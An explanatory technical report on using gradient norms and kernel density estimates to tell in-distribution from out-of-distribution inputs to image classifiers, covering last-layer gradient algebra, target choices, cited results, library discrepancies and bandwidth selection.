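# Kernel density estimates of model gradients for telling in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs

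## What are in-distribution inputs, out-of-distribution inputs and model gradients?

A neural network produces an output for any input, even one that has nothing to do with its training data. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to flag such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two cases where this matters: a diagnostic system that encounters a disease absent from its training data, and a driving system that should hand control to a human in an unknown situation.

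Most detectors use the network's output or its internal activations, but some use gradients, which measure how much the network's error would change if its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, changed slightly. Researchers compute a gradient for each input, reduce it to one number, usually its size, and compare the numbers for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A kernel density estimate turns each group's numbers into a smooth curve that is higher where more values fall. Plotting the curves on the same chart shows how far the groups differ and how much they overlap.

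Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, use the example of a digit classifier that receives an image of a cat to illustrate the problem. Suppose the classifier learned from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Its only possible answers are the digits 0 to 9, so it cannot answer "not a digit".

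### From the image to the class probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. All the layers except the last turn this grid into the feature vector h, a list of numbers that encodes features of the image. The last layer is linear. For each class k, it multiplies the entries of h by that class's weights and adds up the results, usually with a constant, to give a raw score z_k, called a logit. The digit classifier has ten logits.

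The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_9))

If the logit for "3" is 5 and the other nine are 0, the softmax output p gives "3" a probability of 0.94. Raising that logit to 7 raises the probability to 0.99. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) cite the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax as a reason networks seldom spread probability evenly across classes, even for inputs that belong to none of them. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, the top class received an average probability of 91%. For black-and-white versions of the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, the average was 87%.

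So the model will probably classify the cat as some digit, with high confidence. The probabilities are still useful, since Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones. But someone who sees a single prediction can't tell from a figure of 87% or 91% that the input is unfamiliar.

### Loss, gradient and a single test input

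Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. With the probabilities above, the loss is about 0.06 if the image shows a 3 and about 5.1 if it shows an 8.

The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) gives the step as θ′ = θ − η∇J(θ), where θ is the weights, J is the loss and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. For a given learning rate, a larger gradient means a larger step.

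A program can compute a gradient without updating the network's weights. It passes one test image through the network, computes a loss, works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus (backpropagation) and records the gradient. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use gradients this way in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. They measure the change an input would call for but never apply it, so the network is exactly the same for the next image.

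The correct label is not available at test time, and for the cat, none of the ten labels would be correct. Researchers therefore use a substitute target, and they have chosen different ones. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, used the class that the network predicts. Lee and AlRegib used a label that marks every class as present at once. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, used a uniform target, which for ten digits assigns a probability of 0.1 to each. A gradient plot depends on the chosen loss and target as well as on the network and the images.

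The choice even affects which group should have the larger gradients. Lee and AlRegib reasoned that an unfamiliar image requires both new features and a new link between features and label, so its gradient should be larger. Huang and colleagues, who used a uniform target, expected the reverse. For a familiar digit, a network usually puts most of its probability on one class, so making its output uniform would take a larger change. Igoe and colleagues pointed out this conflict and rejected the first explanation because, in their experiments, gradients from the last layer alone did as well as those from the whole network, or better.

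The last layer's gradient also takes the least computation, because backpropagation can stop after one step. With 512 entries in h and ten classes, the layer has 5,120 weights, so its gradient has 5,120 entries, though a short formula in h and p gives all of them. To place an image on a one-dimensional chart, researchers usually take the gradient norm, a single number that measures the gradient's size. The L1 norm, for instance, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

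### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. It can be new to the network, so a digit from the MNIST test set is ID for a classifier trained on MNIST. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. In most tests, that distribution consists of classes the model was not trained on. A photo of a cat is OOD for the MNIST classifier but would be ID for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

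*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD relative to a reference distribution if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference distribution has almost none. The definition covers inputs and labels together, and it applies to whole distributions, so it does not determine whether a single image is OOD. In practice, researchers treat one dataset as ID and datasets that share no classes with it as OOD. The datasets need cleaning first. For *OpenOOD*, the earlier version of the suite, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed 1,207 images from one OOD dataset because the images showed CIFAR-10 classes.

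Inputs can also change in appearance while their classes stay the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the rule linking input to label intact. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted inputs as ID, since a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should recognise it. By the same reasoning, a blurred 7 is ID for the digit classifier, and a detector that rejects it has made a mistake.

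Definitions of OOD vary. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, treat abnormal classes and abnormal conditions as two kinds of anomaly, and test the second kind on traffic signs in rain, snow and haze. Density plots for blurred traffic signs and for cat photographs therefore show the effects of different kinds of anomaly, even if both sets of images are labelled "OOD". A misclassified input can still be ID, such as a badly written 4 that the network classifies as a 9.

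OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs are clearly different from it. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues class notMNIST (typeface characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing) as near-OOD. Both have plain backgrounds like MNIST's. Their far-OOD group contains textures, scenes and photographs of objects, including CIFAR-10. The cat is therefore an easy, far-OOD input. It differs from a digit in texture, background and shape, so a detector could flag it without responding to what the picture shows.

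For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, the division between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found similarity of meaning too ambiguous there, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. This sorting is part of the reason detectors do better on far-OOD than on near-OOD ImageNet sets. The labels also differ between publications. Yang and colleagues listed iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs, as near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues listed it as far-OOD a year later, and the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD again.

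### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Inputs that score at or above the threshold pass as ID, and the detector flags the rest as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability as the score, but a gradient norm can be used instead. In this report, a higher score means a more familiar input. If cats (OOD) have larger gradient norms than digits (ID) under some loss, the score is therefore the negative of the norm.

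A stricter threshold lets fewer cats through but rejects more real digits. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, because one kind of input may be far more common than the other. If 99 in 100 inputs are digits, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate even though it rejects no cats.

Researchers mostly report two other numbers. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, though many papers write these as 50 and 100. Suppose three digits score 9, 8 and 4, and three photographs score 6, 3 and 2. The digit scores higher in eight of the nine possible digit-photograph pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Using the top softmax probability as the score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured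 an AUROC of 95% for MNIST digits against black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs and 85% against notMNIST.

FPR95 describes performance at a single threshold, chosen so that 95% of ID inputs pass. It is the share of OOD inputs that also pass, so a lower value is better. With 10,000 test digits as the ID inputs, 9,500 pass. If 2,000 out of 10,000 cat photographs also pass, FPR95 is 20%.

A detector can look fairly good by AUROC and still do poorly by FPR95. Huang and colleagues tested the top softmax probability of an ImageNet classifier as a detector, with iNaturalist images as OOD inputs. The AUROC was 87.6%, but the FPR95 was 63.7%, so the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted nearly two thirds of the OOD images.

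Readers who compare papers should check which group counts as "positive", because swapping the groups and reversing the score changes FPR95, though not AUROC. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

### Where gradient plots come from and what they are for

No single paper founded the practice of plotting gradient densities for ID and OOD inputs or introduced it as a named method, so an account of it has to combine work on gradient scores, density estimation and the evaluation of detectors. In a 2018 forerunner, Oberdiek and colleagues plotted gradient measures from a digit classifier for digits, letters, CIFAR-10 photographs and noise. From 2020 on, several groups asked whether a network's gradients differ for unfamiliar inputs and illustrated their answers with distributions.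 Kwon and colleagues drew histograms for MNIST and reported the percentage of samples in the overlap. Lee and AlRegib showed that a network trained on MNIST had far smaller gradients for MNIST than for four other image datasets, but they plotted averages per class, which hide much of the spread among single images. Huang and colleagues plotted last-layer gradient norms and found that the order of the ID and OOD groups flipped when they replaced the uniform target with the predicted class. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) extended such plots to networks that generate images. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drew similar plots for the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes.

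For the digit classifier, the plot is meant to show whether, under one fixed loss and target, the gradient norms of cat photographs fall in a range that the norms of digits rarely reach. Comparing averages cannot settle this, because two groups with different averages may still overlap heavily. AUROC and FPR95 measure the separation but discard the shape of the distributions, which can matter. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Park and colleagues found two distinct humps in the curvature values of each OOD dataset, so a single average would have described neither cluster.

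## What does the last-layer gradient of one input contain?

For a linear last layer followed by softmax, the gradient is exactly the product of the feature vector h and the difference between the softmax output p and the target. This is why changing the loss can reverse the order of the same two images.

### From the loss to the weights

Write the target as a list q with one entry for each of the C classes, where the entries sum to one. For a training image of a 3, q has a 1 at "3" and a 0 everywhere else, which researchers call a one-hot target. The cross-entropy between a target and the network's output is

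L = −(q_1 log p_1 + … + q_C log p_C)

Putting the softmax formula in place of each p_k turns this into

L = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) − (q_1 z_1 + … + q_C z_C)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to the logit z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. The derivative of the remaining part is q_k. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

The weight W_kj multiplies the feature h_j on its way into z_k. If the weight rises by a small amount, the logit rises by h_j times that amount, and the chain rule gives

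∂L/∂W_kj = (p_k − q_k) h_j

Arranged in a matrix with one row per class and one column per feature, these entries form the outer product of p − q and h. Each row is h scaled by that class's error. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same expression for one-hot targets. Igoe and colleagues point out that if the layer also adds a constant to each logit, the constant can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.

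For a given target, the last-layer gradient depends only on the features h and the predicted probabilities p. In the digit classifier with 512 features and ten classes, these 522 numbers determine all 5,120 entries of the gradient. The network computes p from h with fixed weights, so h alone is enough. Two images with the same h therefore have the same last-layer gradient for the same target, even if one shows a digit and the other a cat. If the earlier layers have discarded whatever distinguishes the cat, this gradient can't contain it, whatever loss is applied to the output.

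The L1 norm splits into two factors:

L1 norm = (|h_1| + |h_2| + …) × (|p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_C − q_C|)

The feature term on the left is the size of h, and the output term on the right is the distance between the network's output and the target. Huang and colleagues derived this split for the uniform target and called the factors U and V. The gradient's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, splits the same way into a product of two L2 norms.

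They also varied the softmax temperature, which divides all the logits before the exponentials, and this happens to check the split. At a temperature of 0.0625, every logit is 16 times larger, so nearly all the probability should land on one class for almost any image. The output term is then close to constant, and the gradient norm should rank images by the size of h alone. Averaged over four OOD datasets, the AUROC was 74.74% for the gradient norm at that temperature and 74.65% for the size of h.

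### Choosing a target without a label

At test time, q can be chosen freely, and the uniform target sets each q_k to 1/C. Huang and colleagues describe their loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, from the uniform distribution to the softmax output. This loss differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so it has the same gradient. This gradient also equals the average of the gradients for all C one-hot labels. The output term is zero when p is uniform and approaches 2(C − 1)/C when one class takes all the probability, so a confident prediction gives a large norm. Igoe and colleagues identified the output term, up to a factor of two, as the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution.

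Using the predicted class as the target gives the opposite pattern. For a one-hot target on class k, the error on that class has size 1 − p_k, and the other probabilities also sum to 1 − p_k, so the gradient's L1 norm is 2(1 − p_k) times that of h. When k is the predicted class, a confident prediction therefore gives a small norm. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) justifies this target by assuming that an optimally trained network is as confident as possible in its prediction, and that the prediction is then correct.

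Ash and colleagues used it instead for active learning, where an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. They wanted examples whose true label would cause a large update, but they did not have the label, so they used the predicted class. They proved that this choice gives the smallest last-layer gradient, in L2 norm, of any one-hot label, so its norm is a lower bound on the norm for the true label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) applies the method to comments in a study of hate speech on TikTok, and also takes a large gradient as a sign of uncertainty.

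A third option is to use the model's own probabilities, but the result depends on whether the norm is taken before or after averaging over labels. If q equals p, the error p − q is zero, so the gradient is zero for every input and in every layer. Averaging the one-hot gradients with p as the weights gives the same result. Igoe and colleagues nonetheless report average AUROCs for the squared norm of this averaged gradient of 0.725 over the whole network and 0.741 for the last layer. A score that is zero for every input has an AUROC of 0.5, so these figures probably reflect rounding or some detail of the computation. Their proposal, ExGrad, takes the norm for each label before averaging. In the last layer, this gives the size of h times 2Σp_k(1 − p_k), a factor that is small for confident predictions.

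The order also matters for the uniform target. Taking the L1 norm of the gradient for each label and then averaging with equal weights gives 2(1 − 1/C) times the L1 norm of h, so p no longer appears in the result.

The energy loss needs no target at all. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use

E = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

whose derivative with respect to z_k is −p_k. The last-layer gradient is then −p_k h_j for each weight. Because the probabilities sum to one, the output term of the L1 norm is always 1, and the norm is the size of h. A density plot of L1 norms under this loss is a plot of feature sizes and contains no separate information about how confident the network was. The L2 norm keeps some, since it multiplies the L2 size of h by that of p. Wu and colleagues avoid the loss of information by working with the gradient's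 direction as well as its size.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a familiar input has h = (2, 1, 0), whose L1 size is 3, and p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). With the uniform target, the errors are 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283. The three rows of the gradient are (1.13, 0.57, 0), (−0.57, −0.28, 0) and (−0.57, −0.28, 0). Their absolute values sum to 3.4, which equals the L1 size of h times the L1 size of the errors, 3 × 1.133.

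An unfamiliar input has an h of size 2 and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its output term is 0.333, so its gradient norm is 2 × 0.333 = 0.67. The familiar input's gradient norm is about five times as large.

With the predicted class as the target, the familiar input's norm is 2 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.6 and the unfamiliar input's is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. Changing only the target has reversed the order. Either score can tell these two inputs apart if its sign is set correctly.

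Another unfamiliar input might have an h of size 4 and p = (0.95, 0.025, 0.025). Unfamiliar inputs can receive confident predictions, as random noise did in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments.

| Loss or target | Output term | Familiar | Unfamiliar, unsure | Unfamiliar, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | sum of distances between p_k and 1/C | 3.4 | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| Predicted class | 2(1 − largest p_k) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
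| Own probabilities (ExGrad) | 2Σp_k(1 − p_k) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Under the uniform target, a large norm indicates a familiar input, but the unfamiliar input with the confident prediction has the largest norm of the three. Under the predicted class, a small norm indicates a familiar input, but this same input has the smallest. The norms in the other two rows fail in the same way. Each of these norms depends only on how large h is and how the probability is spread, and by both measures this input looks more familiar than the familiar one. Its h might still point in an unusual direction, which a norm doesn't measure.

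### The reversal on ImageNet

In Huang and colleagues' plots for an ImageNet network, the order of the ID and OOD norms reversed, as the algebra predicts. With the predicted class as the target, the two distributions were also wide and overlapped heavily.

Huang and colleagues also used both norms as detection scores, reversing the sign of the one-hot norm so that higher again meant more familiar. On images from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, FPR95 was 46.5% with the uniform target, 48.35 percentage points lower than with the one-hot target. The one-hot score's FPR95 was therefore about 95%. A score unrelated to familiarity would do as well, because a threshold that passes 95% of ID images would also pass 95% of OOD images.

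Even with the sign set correctly, the uniform target and the predicted class do not work equally well. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the uniform target's use of all the classes. The factorisation suggests a further reason. In their network, ImageNet images tended to have a larger h as well as a more confident p. Under the uniform target, both factors are therefore larger for familiar images, and multiplying them widens the gap. Under the predicted class, the output term is smaller for familiar images while the feature term is larger, so they partly cancel. In the three-class example, multiplying by the size of h increases the ratio between the familiar and the unsure input from 3.4 to 5.1 under the uniform target, but reduces it from 5 to 3.3 under the predicted class.

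Their figures for SUN support this account. Without the feature term, the one-hot score is −2(1 − largest p_k), which ranks images exactly as the top softmax probability does. Huang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 80.0% for the top softmax probability on the same images, so multiplying by the size of h made a mediocre score useless. However, the algebra doesn't require h to be larger for familiar inputs. In a network where it was smaller for them, the multiplication would improve the one-hot score instead.

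### Why one group expected larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs

Lee and AlRegib illustrated their expectation with a classifier trained on dogs and horses that is given a new label, such as "car". If the picture is familiar, the classifier would only need to learn a link to that label, but for an unfamiliar picture it would also need to learn new features. They called such labels, including the all-classes label they used in practice, confounding labels.

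The group developed the idea in two further papers. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) describe a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 8 and expect an image of a dog to require more change to the model than a 9 would. They argue that labels from the training classes are suitable only when the input is known to be ID. Lee and colleagues (2023) compare two imaginary networks that are each given a 1. One was trained on 0 and 6 and has no feature for a straight line. The other was also trained on 7, from which it learned such a feature, so it would need to change less.

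This reasoning applies to the weights that compute features, which the last layer doesn't have. The last layer's gradient is h times an error, regardless of what changes the earlier layers might need.

Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately as present or absent. When every class is marked as present, the "absent" terms vanish and the loss is −(log p_1 + … + log p_C)/C. If the p_k are softmax probabilities, this is exactly the cross-entropy with a uniform target, which is how Igoe and colleagues treat it. Under the same loss, one input's last-layer gradient can't be both larger and smaller than another's, so at most one of the two expectations can hold for a given pair of inputs.

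Lee and AlRegib describe the loss as acting on the logits, so it may not use softmax. Binary cross-entropy often converts each logit into a probability separately, with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With the sigmoid, the error for class k would be (σ(z_k) − 1)/C. The output term would depend on how high each logit is, so an input with uniformly low logits would have a large gradient. Softmax would give the same input a uniform p and a gradient of zero.

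### What the layer-by-layer plots measured

The evidence for larger gradients comes mostly from layers other than the last. Lee and AlRegib's MNIST plots show squared L2 norms of the gradients for several sets of weights in ResNet-18, an image network. The gap between MNIST and the OOD datasets is clearer in some parts of the network than in others. The loss values overlapped across datasets. The 2023 plots cover one convolutional layer from each of the network's residual blocks, the groups of layers that make up a ResNet. The gradients in these layers also separated MNIST from the other datasets, while the activation sizes overlapped.

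Gradients in these layers depend on more than h and p. To compute a layer's gradient, backpropagation passes the error p − q back through the weights of all later layers and combines it with that layer's activations. The gap can therefore be large in a convolutional layer but reversed or absent in the last layer.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the difference between ID and OOD gradients shrank as the training set became more complex. They concluded that richer training data gives a network features that are also useful for unfamiliar images. Low accuracy could also explain the smaller difference. Their ImageNet network classified only 32% of its test images correctly, compared with 98% for the MNIST network, and a network that usually misclassifies familiar images could have large gradients for them because of those errors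 alone.

In the 2022 paper, the group plotted the L2 norms of gradients for CIFAR-10 images and for adversarial versions, altered slightly to make the network err. The adversarial images had much larger gradients. This fits the group's expectation, but they still show CIFAR-10 classes, so the comparison doesn't test new classes.

The group's detection results don't show whether OOD gradients are larger or smaller either, because the detector can learn either pattern in any layer. Lee and AlRegib collect the squared gradient norm for every set of weights into a list and train a small two-layer network to tell ID lists from OOD lists. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.84%, but it had trained on gradients from SVHN images. Huang and colleagues objected that such a detector can overfit to the OOD data in the test. They retrained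 it for ImageNet with random noise in place of real OOD images and measured an average FPR95 of 70.2%, against 54.7% for their own score. The trained detector was better on one of the four datasets, a collection of textures, with 43.4% against 61.4%.

A trained detector also makes the choice of target matter less. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tried several labels with a CIFAR-10 network. Replacing the all-classes label with the predicted class lowered the AUROC from 99.90% to 99.84% on SVHN, and from 96.88% to 95.09% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The largest drop among their OOD sets was from 74.94% to 70.97% on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. These changes are small compared with the 48-point change in FPR95 on SUN. Huang and colleagues used one number from one layer, with a direction fixed in advance, whereas the trained detector could combine many layers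 and learn the direction of each.

### Opposite signs in papers and software

Some papers still say whether gradients are larger for ID or OOD inputs without specifying the target used in the loss. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) says that gradients tend to be larger and more erratic for OOD inputs. Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, describe gradient norms as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) says that gradients are larger for ID inputs, but it specifies a uniform target. Wu and colleagues state both directions. In their introduction, they write that gradients are generally smaller for ID data and that this observation inspired methods such as that of Huang and colleagues, but in their review of earlier work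 they write that the same method finds smaller norms for OOD data.

The pytorch-ood library, a Python collection of OOD detectors, contains one detector for each view. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, the GradNorm class follows Lee and AlRegib in adding up the squared L2 norms and treating a large total as a sign of an OOD input. In the research literature, GradNorm refers to Huang and colleagues' method, which the library calls GradNormKL. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* shows that this class reverses the sign of the L1 norm, so that a small gradient indicates an OOD input.

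The library's GradNorm omits the trained detector and uses the total directly. According to the documentation, this tends to give an AUROC of about 0.5 when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex. GradNorm's loss applies the all-classes label to softmax probabilities and sums over classes, so it equals C times the cross-entropy with a uniform target.

GradNormKL's documentation gives the error for each logit as p_k − 1/C, but its code computes binary cross-entropy with 1/C as the label for each class, which adds terms in log(1 − p_k). In the three-class example, the code would give norms of about 6.6 for the familiar input and 1.1 for the unsure unfamiliar one, instead of 3.4 and 0.67, so the familiar input would still have the larger norm. If both detectors were restricted to the last layer, GradNorm would rate the familiar input as the more likely outlier of the two, and GradNormKL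 would rate the unfamiliar one as more likely.

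## How is a kernel density estimate of gradients made?

A kernel density estimate needs one number per input, but the digit classifier's last-layer gradient has 5,120 entries. Most of the choices therefore come before any smoothing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the network, the loss with its target, and the layer, and keep them the same for all inputs.
2. Pass each image through the network and compute the gradient of that image's loss.
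3. Reduce each gradient to one number, such as its L1 norm.
4. Estimate one density from the ID numbers and another from the OOD numbers.
5. Draw both curves on the same axis.

*DAVIS* (2026), a paper on an activation-based detector, describes the first three steps for Huang and colleagues' method. For the last layer, a program can compute the norm from h and p without backpropagation.

Choosing the network means choosing one set of trained weights, and the plot can change if training continues. In *OOD Detection with immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) stopped the training of Glow at several stages. Glow is a network that generates images and assigns each image a likelihood. As it trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the gap between the ID and OOD histograms of gradient norms widened. When it trained on house numbers (SVHN), the gap shrank until the histograms overlapped.

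*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* found that gradient norms in its generative networks differed between layers by orders of magnitude. A norm taken over the whole network then mostly reflects the few layers with the largest gradients, so the plot doesn't show differences between ID and OOD inputs in the other layers.

Step 2 needs care because training software normally averages the loss over a batch of images and returns a single gradient. The norm of that gradient isn't the average of the separate norms, since entries of opposite sign cancel. Some researchers use batches on purpose. Montazeran and Köthe, for example, add up the losses of five images before taking the gradient, so each point in their plots represents five images. Batching can have a large effect on detection. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative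 Models*, a detector built on gradient norms for a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.52 against photographs of celebrities when given one image at a time, and 0.95 when given five together.

### Choosing the number to plot

A norm is the usual choice, but there are several. Huang and colleagues found that the L1 norm gave better detection than higher-order norms on all four of their OOD datasets, and that the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry, did worst. They suggest that higher-order norms give large entries too much weight. In the last layer, the L∞ norm is the largest feature times the largest class error, so for the digit classifier it ignores the other 511 features.

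Taking the logarithm of the norm turns ratios into distances, so a norm five times as large always lies 1.6 further along the axis, whether the norms are 1 and 5 or 100 and 500. It also turns the product of the two factors in the last-layer norm into a sum, the log of the feature term plus the log of the output term. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* gives a statistical reason for using the logarithm. If a model fits its data well, the squared gradient norm of a layer should roughly follow a chi-square distribution with many degrees of freedom, and its logarithm is then close to normal. The log norms measured in the paper fit a normal distribution well. The argument concerns models trained to maximise likelihood, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a classifier with a uniform target.

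Taking the logarithm of the gradient norm keeps the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. The shape of the density curve changes, because the density of the log norm at log s is s times the density of the norm at s, and the number of peaks can differ. With the predicted class as the target, the logarithm also spreads the most familiar inputs further apart. A top probability of 0.99 gives an output term of 0.02, and a top probability of 0.999999 gives 0.000002. Both predictions are almost certain, but if h has the same size for both, their norms are 9.2 apart on the log axis. The logarithm is undefined for a norm of exactly zero.

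Plotting the gradient of one weight, (p_k − q_k)h_j, keeps the sign, which a norm discards. But the digit classifier has 5,120 such weights, and a researcher who looks through all of them will probably find a few that show a clear gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, even if most show none. Many networks also set negative features to zero. If h_j is zero for a large share of the images, the gradient is zero for them too, and a KDE smooths the resulting spike into a wider bump.

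A projection is a weighted sum of all the entries that gives the gradient's position along one direction. Wu and colleagues took their directions either from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training gradients vary most, or from the average gradient of each class. *GradPCA* combines the two by applying principal component analysis to the class averages. The plot depends on the direction. In Wu and colleagues' density plots, the OOD values fell within the range of the ID values in the first *C* dimensions, where *C* is roughly the number of classes, but were noticeably larger in later dimensions. A single direction also captures little of the gradient. The part of a test gradient that the projection missed was still 62% as long as the whole gradient with ten principal components, and 8% as long with 200.

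Other summaries of the gradient are possible. *Gradient Short-Circuit* takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features and computes the share of its L1 norm in the few largest coordinates. It reports more concentrated gradients for iNaturalist images than for ImageNet images. If those features feed directly into a linear last layer, as h does, this gradient is the predicted class's row of weights. It would be identical for every image with the same prediction, so any difference between the two sets of images could only come from which classes the network predicts.

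### Pooled entries are not independent observations

Another option is to skip the reduction and estimate a density from all the entries of the gradients. Wu and colleagues drew a plot of this kind from two images, one from ImageNet and one from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Each curve shows the distribution of entries in one image's reduced gradient. The two curves differ clearly, but another pair of images might give a different result.

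Pooling the entries of many images doesn't solve the problem. A thousand digits would give 5.12 million values but only 1,000 independent observations, because h and p determine all the entries of an image's gradient. The usual rules make the bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/5), so a program that counts every entry as an observation would choose a bandwidth less than a fifth as wide as the one for 1,000 observations. The curve would then show detail that might not appear with a new set of images.

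The pooled curves for digits and cats could also overlap heavily even if every digit had a larger gradient norm than every cat. Both p and q sum to one, so for each feature the errors p_k − q_k sum to zero across the classes, and the entries of every image's gradient average exactly zero. The two curves therefore have the same mean and can differ only in width and shape.

### The formula

Murray Rosenblatt (1956) and Emanuel Parzen (1962) introduced kernel density estimation independently of each other. Given the numbers x_1, …, x_n from one group of inputs, the estimated density at a point x is

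f̂(x) = (1/(n b)) × [K((x − x_1)/b) + … + K((x − x_n)/b)]

where b is the bandwidth (most textbooks write h) and K is the kernel, the function that gives the bump its shape. The Gaussian kernel is K(u) = exp(−u²/2)/√(2π), which makes each bump a normal curve with standard deviation b. Each bump has an area of 1/n, so the area under the whole curve is 1. The shape of the kernel matters little. As Chen explains in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (2017), the common kernels differ only slightly in their error, while the bandwidth can change the picture completely.

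Suppose five inputs have log norms of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.2. The density at 1.6, in the empty stretch between 1.3 and 2.0, depends on how far the bumps reach:

| Log norm | Distance from 1.6 | Kernel value, b = 0.1 | Kernel value, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.00000 | 0.194 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.00013 | 0.290 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.00443 | 0.333 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.00013 | 0.290 |
| 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.00000 | 0.194 |
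| Sum | | 0.0047 | 1.301 |
| Sum divided by n b | | 0.009 | 0.52 |

With the smaller bandwidth, the curve has one hump near 1.2 and another near 2.1, and is close to zero between them. With the larger bandwidth, the same data give a single hump that peaks at a height of 0.54 just below 1.4, so the curve is still close to its maximum at 1.6.

### Bandwidth rules

Chen splits the error of a KDE into two parts. The systematic part is about b²f″(x)/2 for a Gaussian kernel, where f is the true density and f″ its second derivative. Since f″ is negative at the top of a hump and positive in a valley, smoothing lowers humps and fills valleys, more so for a wide bandwidth. The random part comes from the particular inputs in the sample. Its variance is about 0.28f(x)/(n b), so it grows as the bandwidth gets narrower. Squaring both parts and adding them up along the axis gives an expected total error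 of about

(b⁴/4) R + 0.28/(n b)

where R is the integral of f″(x)² and measures how sharply the true density bends. The total is smallest at b = (0.28/(nR))^(1/5). The true density is unknown, though, so R has to come from somewhere else.

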